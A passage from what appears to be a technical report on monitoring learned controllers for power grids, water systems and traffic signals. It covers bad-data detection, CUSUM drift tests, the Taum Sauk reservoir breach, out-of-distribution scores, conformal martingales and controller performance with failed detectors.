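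The residuals of meters C and D both exceed 3, but C is healthy. Its residual is large only because D has raised the estimate. The estimator should therefore remove one measurement at a time and solve again, as in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020). Without D, the estimate is 400 kV and J is 2, well below the new limit of 5.99, and all three remaining meters pass.

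An estimator can also minimise the sum of the absolute residuals instead of the sum of their squares. *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source estimation package, offers this as a more robust method. With the four readings above, any estimate between 400 and 401 kV minimises the sum, so the bad meter has almost no influence.

Both methods need spare measurements. With only meters A and D, the estimate would be 404 kV with residuals of −4 and 4, and the data would not show which meter to remove.

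The network model can also be wrong. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) notes that the predicted values depend on which lines are connected. If the control centre records an open breaker as closed, several healthy meters around it can have large residuals at once. An operator should check the breaker before discarding the meters' readings.

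### Why errors that fit the model pass

Now suppose the true voltage is 400 kV and three of the meters share a wrong scale factor after a software update. They read 408, 409 and 407 kV, while the fourth correctly reads 400. The estimate is 406 kV, J is again 50, and the largest normalised residual belongs to the correct meter. The estimator removes that meter, solves again, gets 408 kV and detects no further errors.

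If all four meters read 8 kV too high, J does not change at all. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) explains the general case with a linear model, in which the predicted measurements are Hx. If the measurements change by Hc, for any c, the estimate changes by c and the residual stays the same:

r = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

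The bad readings look exactly like good readings from a grid in a different state. Lowering the alarm threshold cannot help, because the errors add nothing to the residual. Likewise, a water balance still closes if the level sensor and both flow meters are wrong in amounts that cancel out.

### Finding slow drift with a cumulative sum

Slow drift causes a different difficulty, because each residual is too small to stand out from the noise. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be chance. It first expresses each residual as a number of standard deviations from its normal mean, y = (x − μ) / σ, and then keeps two running sums:

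C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

The upper sum detects readings that have become too high, and the lower sum detects readings that have become too low. Both start at zero, and an alarm sounds when either exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k pulls the sums back towards zero while the sensor is healthy. Designers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

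The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated values, using k = 0.5 and h = 5. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth value onwards.

| Sample | Deviation y | Upper sum C⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at sample 12, the fifth after the change. No single value exceeds three standard deviations, so an ordinary limit on each reading would have missed the shift.

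With these settings, the chapter gives an average of 465 samples between false alarms and 10.4 samples to detect a one-sigma shift. The tables in *XCHART Statement*, from the manual for the statistical software SAS, match these figures. They also show that the false-alarm figure is for both sums together. A monitor that runs only the upper sum would average 931 samples between false alarms.

At one sample every five minutes, a false alarm every 465 samples means one every 39 hours per sensor. A utility with 100 such sensors would get one every 23 minutes, and its operators would soon stop paying attention. The remedy is a higher threshold. The figures below for thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 come from the SAS tables, and those for 11 come from an approximation that *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) attributes to David Siegmund.

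| Threshold h | Time between false alarms, one sensor | Time between false alarms, 100 sensors | Average time to detect a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 hours | 8 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 39 hours | 23 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 6 | 4.4 days | 64 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 11 | 1.8 years | 6.7 days | 1 hour 52 minutes |

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 11 makes false alarms about 400 times rarer and slightly more than doubles the detection delay. A two-hour delay is acceptable for an ammonium probe that drifts over six weeks, but too long for a level sensor in a tank that can overflow in 10 minutes. Large, sudden errors also need a simple limit on each reading, which detects them slightly sooner. A three-sigma limit detects a three-sigma shift in 2.0 samples on average, compared with 2.6 for the CUSUM.

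All these figures assume that successive deviations are independent, but in raw water levels and traffic counts they are not. A water level that is high now will probably still be high in five minutes. Bourazas gives an example in which a test designed to average 200 samples between false alarms averages only 38, because half of each deviation carries over into the next. He recommends predicting each value from the previous ones and applying the CUSUM to the prediction errors.

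The prediction for a drifting sensor should not come only from that sensor's recent history, because a model that keeps updating will follow the drift. The same problem arises if the software recalculates the normal mean μ every week. A second probe or regular laboratory samples give a fixed reference.

After a technician recalibrates a probe, the monitor can start both sums at h/2 instead of zero, in case the recalibration failed. With h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

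### The Taum Sauk reservoir failure

Early on 14 December 2005, pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri. Water poured over the wall and washed away about 200 m of the embankment. The reservoir's 5.4 million m³ of water escaped within about 25 minutes, swept through a state park and destroyed the park superintendent's home. The plant had no learned controller, but one relying on the same level readings would have faced the same problem.

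The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US hydroelectric dams, appointed an independent panel to investigate the breach. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) traced the bad water-level readings to a change in 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks. The company installed three new pressure sensors in pipes, which it did not anchor to the concrete because that would have pierced the liner. The pipes came loose and bowed sideways, which lifted the sensors. With less water above them, the sensors measured less pressure, so the indicated level was too low.

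Staff had weeks of warning. In late September, they saw water within 10 cm of the top of the wall, higher than the instruments indicated. One sensor was reading about 30 cm above the other two, so they took it out of the average and added 12 cm to the result. Because the water was higher than indicated, the sensor they removed may have been the most accurate. In early October, they found the bowed pipes and lowered the pumps' shutoff level by about 0.6 m. They had a stronger mounting designed by the end of that month but postponed installing it until spring.

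A check on the rate of change would have caught the fault on the final night. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) reports that the indicated level fell by almost half a metre in one minute while both pumps were filling the reservoir. Over 20 minutes it rose by about 0.36 m, but that much pumping should have raised it by about 0.9 m. The control system recorded the rate of change but had no alarm for abnormal values.

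The pipe between the reservoir and the power station also had a pressure gauge, which on 13 December indicated a level 1.3 m higher than the reservoir's sensors did. The gauge was less precise and could not give a reliable level while the pumps ran, and its difference from the other sensors had varied with water temperature through the year. An alarm based on it would have needed a temperature correction and a wide tolerance, but 1.3 m was several times the reservoir's normal safety margin of about 0.3 m.

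The last defence was a pair of probes near the top of the wall, designed to stop the pumps when water touched them. After the accident, investigators found that the probes still worked but had failed to stop the pumps because of where they were and how AmerenUE had programmed them.

| Water level or probe | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Level on the operators' screens when the last pump stopped | 1.0 m below |
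| Lower backup probe | 0.12 m above |
| Upper backup probe | 0.21 m above |
| Likely highest water level | About 0.2 m above |

The wall had settled unevenly over four decades, and 33 of its panels were lower than the upper probe. The original program stopped the pumps if either probe got wet. After some false trips, AmerenUE changed it to stop them only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds. The upper probe probably never touched the water. FERC calculated that the original logic, with a 10-second delay, would have kept at least 9 cm of water from going over the wall. It would not have prevented the overflow, because even the lower probe was too high.

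Hendron and colleagues also blamed the lack of a spillway. A spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure even if no sensor had been working.

### What no monitor can detect

Better software could have caught the Taum Sauk fault, because the plant had other evidence to check the level against. Some systems have no such evidence. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proved a limit for monitors in the Simplex architecture, using mobile phone networks as the example. If too many channels can be wrong at once, a safe plant and an unsafe one can produce identical readings. Any monitor that reads only those channels must then either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger. More computing power or a perfect model of the plant would not remove this limit.

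The monitor can avoid this with up to q wrong channels only if it could still determine whether the plant is safe after losing any 2q channels. When all the sensors directly measure the same quantity, that takes 2q + 1 sensors, or three to tolerate one bad reading and five to tolerate two. The four voltage meters could therefore tolerate one arbitrary error but not three matching ones. The proof allows for the worst possible combination of errors. Random faults will seldom produce it, but a shared cause such as a bad software update can come close.

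A monitor can tolerate more faulty channels if some channels are trusted, meaning that they cannot be corrupted. If the trusted channels are enough to determine the plant's state, the monitor still works even when every other channel is wrong. In Al-Eryani's example network, three trusted counters raised the number of bad channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six.

The design rule is that some of the measurements the monitor uses must lie beyond the reach of any fault that could corrupt the rest. Adding more sensors of the same kind in the same place does not achieve this, as the three at Taum Sauk showed. For each safety limit, the designer should list what the sensors have in common:

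- their mounting and position;
- their power supply and data link;
- their calibration settings and software;
- the physical principle they use.

The wet well's float switch can differ from the level sensor on every item in that list if it also has its own bracket. At a junction, a radar detector on its own circuit can check a camera when fog blocks the camera's view. On the grid, two meters connected to the same voltage transformer count as one source, because an error in the transformer affects both.

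The trusted sensor must also act early enough. For the wet well, operators should measure how far the float switch sits below the lowest point where water can escape, and measure again if the structure settles. They should then raise the float to confirm that the pumps start.

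## Detecting conditions outside the training data

To check whether a learned controller's rule still suits present conditions, the monitor has to compare those conditions with the controller's training data. Independent sensors can confirm that the water in a wet well is at 3.70 m, but not that the rule still suits the pump, storm or town that produced that level.

### Electricity demand in spring 2020

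The first COVID-19 lockdowns caused a large distribution shift in electricity demand. French forecasters predict demand from the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the average error of these models rose from its usual level of about 1% to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and that experts had to correct the forecasts.

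Businesses had closed, so demand fell and its weekday pattern came to resemble a Saturday's. The meters were working correctly. The model's date and temperature inputs were ordinary, and a monitor that checked only those would have found nothing wrong. Their relationship to demand had changed, which showed first in the forecast errors. The previous day's demand, also an input, would have begun to look unusual only a day later.

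Information from outside the model could have given some warning. Italy locked down about a week before France, and Obst and colleagues used Italian electricity demand to adjust a French model in advance. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that data on people's movements could reduce forecast errors for New York City by 2 to 4 percentage points.

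### Distance and density scores

The most direct test measures how far a new input lies from the training inputs:

- Put all inputs on a common scale, usually by subtracting each one's training average and dividing by its standard deviation.
- Measure the distance from the new input to the training data.
- Measure the same distance for normal data that the designer kept out of training.
- Raise an alarm if the new distance is larger than, say, 99% of those normal distances.

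There are several ways to measure the distance. A nearest-neighbour score averages the distances to the few most similar training examples. A density score estimates how common such inputs were in training, for example by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the data. The Mahalanobis distance fits a single bell curve and allows for inputs that normally move together. For two inputs on the common scale, z₁ and z₂, with correlation ρ, it is

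d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two approaches to a junction each average 10 vehicles in the morning peak, with a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 between their counts. Counts of 16 and 16 give a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, which is unremarkable. Counts of 16 and 4 are also each 1.5 standard deviations from average, but they give a distance of 6.7 because the two roads normally fill together. One of them may be closed upstream.

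These scores don't depend on outcomes, so they can trigger an alarm on the first unusual input. They work less well when there are many inputs. If a grid has 900 independent voltage readings, the squared distance averages 900 and varies by about 42 from moment to moment. One reading that is five standard deviations off adds only about 25, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Distance scores also miss any change that doesn't affect the inputs. For example, if a contractor fits a larger pump, the same water level and rain forecast require a different command.

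### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately for the same task, each from a different random starting point or a different sample of the data. The models' predictions are similar where training data are plentiful but spread out elsewhere, because the data there do little to make them agree. A monitor can therefore use the spread to measure how unfamiliar the conditions are. A version called dropout takes less computation because it uses a single neural network, switching off random parts of it and repeating the prediction several times.

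The spread among models is different from ordinary randomness in the system. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the system itself, such as a shower that may or may not pass over the town, and more training data won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and relevant data will reduce it. If each model predicts both an average and a standard deviation, the total divides into two parts:

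total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' averages

The first part estimates the randomness, and the second estimates the lack of knowledge. In the illustration below, five models predict the next hour's inflow to a pumping station, in cubic metres.

| Situation | The five average predictions | Each model's standard deviation | Variance from randomness | Variance from disagreement |
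|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showers, common in the training data | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | 10 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Snowmelt, absent from the training data | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 5 | 25 | 800 |

The overall prediction is 50 m³ in both cases, but the right response differs. For the showers, the controller should keep more free space in the tank and continue operating. For the snowmelt, the average is of little use, and there is good reason for the monitor to revert.

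Models in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong, because they learned from the same records. If a contractor replaces a pump with a larger one, for example, every model will confidently predict the behaviour of the old pump.

### Running tests of prediction error

The monitor can detect the new pump by comparing predictions with results. The cumulative-sum test does this for sensors, but its false-alarm rate depends on the errors being normally distributed. A conformal test martingale needs only the weaker assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely as long as nothing changes.

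The method resembles a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that something has changed. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe a family of such tests. A simple version has four steps:

- When an outcome arrives, calculate the prediction error.
- Rank the error against all those so far. The p-value is the share that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
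- Multiply the capital by a betting function, such as 1.5 − p. Its average over all values of p is 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average if nothing has changed.
- Raise an alarm if the capital reaches a threshold.

An unusually large error with p = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a small error with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Fourteen errors in a row with p = 0.1 raise the capital from 1 to 111. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital among a bet on low p-values, a bet on high ones and no bet, because nobody knows in advance whether the errors will grow or shrink.

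The attraction of the method is a result called Ville's inequality. If S is the capital and c is the threshold,

P(S ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With a threshold of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. By comparison, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each reading would raise about 14 a day if it ran every minute. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the conditions for the bound. The important one in practice is exchangeability.

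Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then giving them red wines. The median delay before an alarm ranged from 55 observations, for the model whose accuracy fell most, to 156. Ignoring the sign of the errors slowed detection with every model, so a monitor should record whether a forecast was too high or too low. A controller that makes one forecast an hour would take more than two days to collect even 55 observations.

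Changes that come late take longer to detect, because the gambler gradually loses money before the change. If the capital has fallen to 0.001, it has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the capital has grown since its lowest point. With a threshold of c, the guarantee is then an average of at least c observations before a false alarm. For hourly data and a threshold of 10,000, that is nearly 14 months.

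### Why seasonal data break the guarantee

Errors in traffic, power and water forecasts are rarely exchangeable. If a demand forecast is too low at three on a hot afternoon, it will probably be too low at four as well. A monitor that bets against exchangeability will win both bets, and perhaps several more before evening, even though hot afternoons are nothing new. Seasons have the same effect over months, so a monitor that starts in a mild spring may treat the whole summer as a change.

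Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested whether forecast errors were exchangeable on five public data sets, including electricity, traffic and weather data. They set the alarm threshold at 20, so they would have expected at most 9 of the 180 runs to raise an alarm if the errors were exchangeable, but all 180 did.

Part of the cause was that the models' forecasts overlapped. At every step they predicted the next 96 values, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 values, and one odd hour affected 96 scores in a row. Han and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation that varied only the overlap. Alarms went off in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without the overlap and in 58 or 59 with it.

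Using only every 96th score reduced alarms on the real data from roughly 65% of tests to about 4%. Han and colleagues present this as an observation, because spacing out the scores does not restore the guarantee for real data. The electricity errors, for example, still had a weekly cycle. Spacing also slows detection. Hourly data would yield one score every four days, so the gambler's fourteen winning bets would take eight weeks.

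Newer methods still have this problem. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) still typically assumes independent observations. A utility can use a martingale as an ordinary alarm, but it should set the threshold by running the test on at least a year of normal data and should not quote the 1% figure. Ranking each error only against errors from the same hour and type of day removes some of the daily and weekly pattern.

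### A comparison on simulated power networks

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) compares ensemble disagreement with distance and density scores in simulated distribution networks, the local grids that carry power from substations to customers. A learned controller sets generators, batteries, capacitor banks and transformer taps over a 24-hour day.

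The first network, which Zhang used mainly for illustration, is based on a 20 kV grid with two substations. The second is based on a standard European low-voltage test network with 907 connection points. It has 51 solar units, 102 controllable generators and 13 batteries, and the controller chooses 286 values at each step. All the detection and fallback figures below come from the second network.

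The ensemble's models predict the total reward that will follow from an action, after penalties for breaking voltage and line limits. Each prediction is a whole probability distribution. Zhang measures lack of knowledge as

EU = (1/B) Σ W²(Pᵢ, P*)

Here B is the number of predicted distributions, Pᵢ is one of them, and P* is their average, taken percentile by percentile. W² is the average squared difference between matching percentiles. If all the models predict the same wide distribution, EU is zero and the uncertainty is pure randomness.

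Zhang tested four families of shift:

- **Corrupted observations:** random noise, or attacks that falsify measurements while the grid itself stays the same.
- **Invented stress days:** demand surges, price spikes, and sudden losses or surpluses of solar power.
- **Reshaped days:** demand and solar curves with a different pattern over the day but a similar overall size.
- **Real data from other sources:** for example, household demand from London smart meters and measured sunshine from a US solar database.

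There were also milder artificial days, which a neural network generated from normal ones. Disagreement rose under every shift on the first network, but only slightly for the milder days and the reshaped curves.

The table gives the results for the second network. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar day scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each score and the harm on the unfamiliar days, measured against a reference controller. A correlation of 1 means the score and the harm rank the days in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

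| Score | AUROC | Familiar days flagged when 95% of unfamiliar days are caught | Rank correlation with lost reward | Rank correlation with extra constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, 5 to 11 models | 0.971–0.986 | 5.8–7.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
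| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

Every method could distinguish unfamiliar days from familiar ones, and the ensemble was little or no better at this than the others. But only the ensemble's score rose with the harm. Although the other scores correlated negatively with harm, those correlations varied by about 0.2 between trained models, so they are best treated as no relationship. The ensemble's score probably differs because it measures disagreement among its members about reward. An unusual input that barely affects the result adds little to that score, but it raises a density score as much as any other unusual input would.

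### Setting the threshold for reversion

Zhang then used the ensemble's score to trigger a fallback controller, an optimisation that finds the cheapest settings for the current step within the network's limits. To set the threshold, the study took simulated stress days that were separate from both the training data and the final test. From each state on those days, it compared the learned controller with the reference controller:

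ΔC = max(0, learned controller's constraint cost − reference constraint cost)

ΔR = max(0, reference reward − learned controller's reward)

States where these gaps were more than three times the acceptable level counted as critical. Zhang calculated EU for each critical state and set the threshold so that a chosen share of these states, the miss tolerance, scored below it. With 200 critical states and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold sits just above the 20 lowest scores, so the monitor would miss those 20 states. Each trained ensemble needs its own threshold because raw scores are not comparable across ensembles.

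| Miss tolerance | Held-out episodes in which the fallback ran | Critical constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Some of that benefit comes from using the fallback so often. Using it in a random 75.8% of episodes would have removed roughly three quarters of the gap at best. The score accounts for the difference between that and 94.0%. At the 20% tolerance the difference is larger, 88.0% with the score against about 62% with random selection.

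The calibration rule limits missed detections but not false alarms, because it does not take familiar, harmless states into account. A utility would have to check separately how often the fallback runs on normal days and weigh that against the consequences of a missed detection.

The study is one author's work, done entirely in simulation, and other teams need to repeat it on other networks. Its detection scores are for whole days, so they don't show how many minutes the monitor would need to react. The shifts change readings, demand, solar output and prices, but none disconnects a line or ages a cable. The models in an ensemble could continue to agree through changes like those. The threshold depends on a reference controller and a set of invented stress days. If a real shift is unlike those days, the miss rate could be well above 10%.

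False measurements can also raise the score, and this fallback depends on readings from the whole network, so the monitor should rule out sensor faults before switching to it.

### Unfamiliar conditions and harmful ones

Wastewater plants provide further evidence that novelty is different from harm. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) studies learned simulators that predict how a plant will respond to planned aeration and chemical dosing. One safeguard is to approve a plan only if it resembles past operation, as measured by nearest-neighbour distance. This safeguard failed on records from two Danish plants. At Avedøre, near Copenhagen, its unsafe acceptance rate was 27%, because unsafe plans resembled past operation. At Agtrup, it also rejected safe plans because they were new.

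Simethy and colleagues added a second check, in which the simulator predicts the result of the whole plan, then repeats the prediction in segments that begin where aeration or inflow changes most. The system withholds approval if one prediction stays within the safety limit and another exceeds it. Requiring plans to be familiar and to pass this check cut the unsafe acceptance rate at Avedøre to 5%. At Agtrup, this strict rule approved no unsafe plans but accepted only 54% of all plans. Readmitting some plans that the distance score had rejected raised acceptance to 63%, still with no unsafe approvals.

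The distance score did worst on a standard simulated plant, where every action it selected was unsafe. The actions closest to the training data happened to be aggressive cuts in oxygen. The test shows that the score can favor unsafe actions, but it had only three groups of scenarios, too few to show how often this happens.

Whether a new condition does harm also depends on the controller. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* trained one controller on a single pattern of traffic demand and another on three patterns, then tested both at a simulated junction. The researchers scored the difference between patterns from 0 (identical) to 1. The first controller still beat well-tuned actuated control on most movements when tested on a pattern that differed by 0.216 from its training pattern. On a pattern that differed by 0.603, it caused longer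 delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The second controller handled that pattern well, with slightly longer delays only on two quiet left turns. A city should therefore set a separate novelty threshold for each controller and reset it after retraining.

A more direct approach is to test whether a shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, track a model's average loss over time and raise an alarm only when it has risen significantly. A demand forecaster with a normal error of 1% might set the limit at 2%. An unusually warm holiday that raised the error to 1.3% would not trigger an alarm, but the 2020 lockdown would. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines a harmful shift as one that affects performance excessively.

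Tests that detect a rise in a model's error normally need the true outcome, which may arrive late. A demand forecast for the next hour can be checked in an hour, but checking an ammonium estimate may take days if it needs a laboratory result. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a test that doesn't need the true outcomes. A rise in forecast error is also only a partial guide to harm. An error of 5% does little harm on a night with plenty of spare generation, but much more during the evening peak.

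For fast systems, the monitor can combine the methods. When a distance or ensemble score gives an early warning, the controller can move to tighter limits. Evidence of actual harm, or a high ensemble score that past tests have linked to harm, then justifies a full reversion. If the plant could overflow or black out before any outcome data arrives, the monitor has to revert on the early warning.

### How a controller changes its own data

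All these tests compare new data with old data, and both depend on the controller in use when they were recorded. Suppose the old pump rules kept a wet well between 1.00 m and 2.00 m, while the learned controller stores water up to 3.00 m until electricity is cheap. A distance score based on the old records would raise an alarm every evening, although the controller is working as intended. The designer should calibrate the score on data from the learned controller's operation, first in simulation and then during a supervised trial.

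A controller can also hide a change in equipment by compensating for it. If wear halves a pump's flow, the controller may run the pump for 20 minutes instead of 10 to bring the water back to its usual level. A monitor that tracks only the water level would miss the wear, so it should also track commands and running times.

When a model keeps learning, its updates can make changes in the data harder to detect from its errors. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into their data and ran the same detector on the errors of a frozen model and a self-updating one. The detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs with the frozen model, but raised none with the self-updating model, because the updates had absorbed the change. A utility that retrains its controller automatically should therefore keep a frozen copy running in the background as a reference.

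A controller that searches for the action with the best predicted result also tends to select actions whose results its model wrongly predicts to be good. Simethy and colleagues tested 27 low-oxygen plans on the standard simulated plant. Seventeen were unsafe, and the learned simulator had classed 15 of those as safe. The unsafe plans included those with the largest energy savings, so a controller that ranked plans by predicted savings would have tended to choose them. Average accuracy on past data would not have revealed this problem, because the old controller did not search for such plans.

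The controller cannot influence some measurements, such as rainfall, air temperature and traffic arriving from outside the controlled area. A separate novelty score for these inputs won't rise merely because the controller has changed how the plant runs. If that score stays normal while the levels, queues or voltages inside the system look unfamiliar, engineers should examine the controller and the equipment before blaming the weather or demand.

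## Running the learned controller on incomplete or repaired data

Once the monitor has traced a problem to a few faulty inputs, the operator can revert to the fallback or keep the learned controller running and try to compensate for them. In the ladder of modes, the second option is learned control on reduced data. It is attractive when the fallback performs much worse, as the fixed plan did at peak demand in Singh and colleagues' simulations, since reverting would mean accepting that loss of performance because of one failed camera.

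Designers have three main ways to keep a learned controller working with damaged data:

- fill in the missing readings with estimates from neighbouring sensors and past data, which is called imputation;
- train the controller on randomly damaged inputs, so that it has met damage before;
- convert the readings into an internal summary that changes little when a sensor fails, and train the controller on the summary.

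### Estimating a missing reading

The simplest estimates are the last good value and the average for that hour and weekday. Both miss anything unusual about today. Neighbouring junctions are better evidence, because cars that leave one junction soon arrive at the next. A store-and-forward model keeps a running count of them:

queue next cycle = queue now + arrivals − departures

Suppose the northern detector fails with 14 cars waiting. In each cycle the junction upstream releases 15 cars, of which 60% normally come this way, and the green lets 12 through. The estimated queue after one cycle is 14 + 9 − 12 = 11 cars. But if a diversion has raised the share to 80%, 12 cars arrive and the true queue is still 14. With the same signal timing, the estimate falls to zero after five cycles while 14 cars are still waiting.

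Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, used this kind of estimate at simulated junctions that had no sensors. They estimated the number of vehicles in each lane from neighbouring junctions' readings at the previous time step, using either a store-and-forward model or a neural network. They also estimated the reward, so that a controller could learn at junctions it never observed. Controllers that used both estimates outperformed fixed timings and controllers that learned only at the junctions with sensors.

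Mei and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates can make training unstable. An estimator can also become less accurate when the control policy changes, because it was trained on traffic under the old policy. A city that retrains its controller on its own logs therefore needs to know which values in those logs are estimates.

### Training with damage, or learning to ignore it

Training on damaged inputs is usually called domain randomisation. The simulator picks a new set of faults in every training episode, so the controller learns not to rely on any single detector. But because a reading of zero could come from a dead detector, the controller has to allow for traffic it can't detect, for example by giving some green time to roads that look empty. This wastes time when most detectors work.

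The third method uses an encoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a short list of numbers. The encoder is trained to produce similar lists from damaged and undamaged readings of the same traffic. Lane counts of 14, 6, 3 and 8 should give nearly the same list as 0, 6, 3 and 8, where the first count is missing. This can work only if the other three counts contain enough information about the missing one. Researchers developed several of these methods for images, where neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, but a dozen lane counts overlap much less.

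### Failed detectors on ten road networks

Al Rafi and colleagues compared all three approaches in *Sim2Signal*. The benchmark covers 18 methods for coping with differences between training and deployment. Six of them address sensing: one reconstructs the readings, one randomises the damage and four learn a summary. The researchers applied them to DQN, a standard learned controller that estimates Q with a neural network, and to PressLight, which learns from the pressure values that MaxPressure uses.

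The ten simulated networks come from five places in the United States, Germany and China. Each lane's detector failed with a probability of 5%, 20%, 50% or 70%, and a failed detector read zero for the whole simulated hour. The highest rates are stress tests, but real detectors can also fail often. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway detectors in which 25% sent no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

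The table shows average travel times for DQN with no mitigation.

| Network | Junctions | Fixed timing | DQN, 5% failed | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 1 | 198 s | 154 s | 154 s | 155 s | 370 s |
| Bullhead City | 1 | 183 s | 168 s | 168 s | 2,499 s | 2,499 s |
| Cologne | 1 | 114 s | 103 s | 103 s | 102 s | 93 s |
| Ingolstadt | 1 | 54 s | 37 s | 37 s | 38 s | 158 s |
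| Hangzhou | 1 | 277 s | 400 s | 400 s | 680 s | 698 s |
| Tempe | 16 | 133 s | 86 s | 90 s | 324 s | 421 s |
| Bullhead City | 3 | 194 s | 177 s | 458 s | 543 s | 1,862 s |
| Cologne | 3 | 169 s | 144 s | 82 s | 82 s | 797 s |
| Ingolstadt | 7 | 107 s | 102 s | 109 s | 750 s | 850 s |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 559 s | 398 s | 450 s | 825 s | 983 s |

At the single Tempe junction, DQN's times hardly rose until more than half the detectors had failed. MaxPressure's times ranged from 269 to 504 seconds and were longer than those of fixed timing at every failure rate.

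Of the other networks, only the two in Cologne and the single junction in Ingolstadt resembled Tempe. At the single Hangzhou junction, DQN was already slower than fixed timing at 5% failure. At the single Bullhead City junction, it worked well at 20% failure, but at 50% only 53 vehicles got through in an hour instead of about 1,350.

Which detectors fail may matter as much as how many fail. On four of the five single-junction networks, travel times were identical at failure rates of 5% and 20%, probably because the same detectors had failed in both tests. On the three-junction Cologne network, traffic moved faster at 20% than at 5%.

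Mitigation often made performance worse. With half the detectors out at the single Tempe junction, travel time under the unmodified DQN controller was 12 seconds longer than in the undamaged training simulator. Under the version trained on randomised damage, it was 342 seconds longer. Randomised training helped PressLight at the same junction, where it reduced the added time from 93 seconds to 65.

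Across all networks and failure rates, reconstruction beat the unmodified controller in 45% of cases with DQN and 58% with PressLight. The four summary methods together did so in 38% of cases with DQN and 50% with PressLight, and randomised training in 33% and 45%. In 30 of the 80 cases, the unmodified controller beat all six methods.

An operator also has to compare the result with the fallback. This table shows on how many of ten networks each controller was faster than fixed timing. "Best of six" is whichever of the six methods did best on each network, which an operator could not know in advance.

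| Detectors failed | DQN, unmodified | DQN, best of six | PressLight, unmodified | PressLight, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 20% | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Mitigation greatly improved several badly failing controllers, but they still performed worse than fixed timing. With half the detectors out at the single Bullhead City junction, the best mitigation method cut travel time under DQN from 2,499 seconds to 284, compared with 183 under fixed timing.

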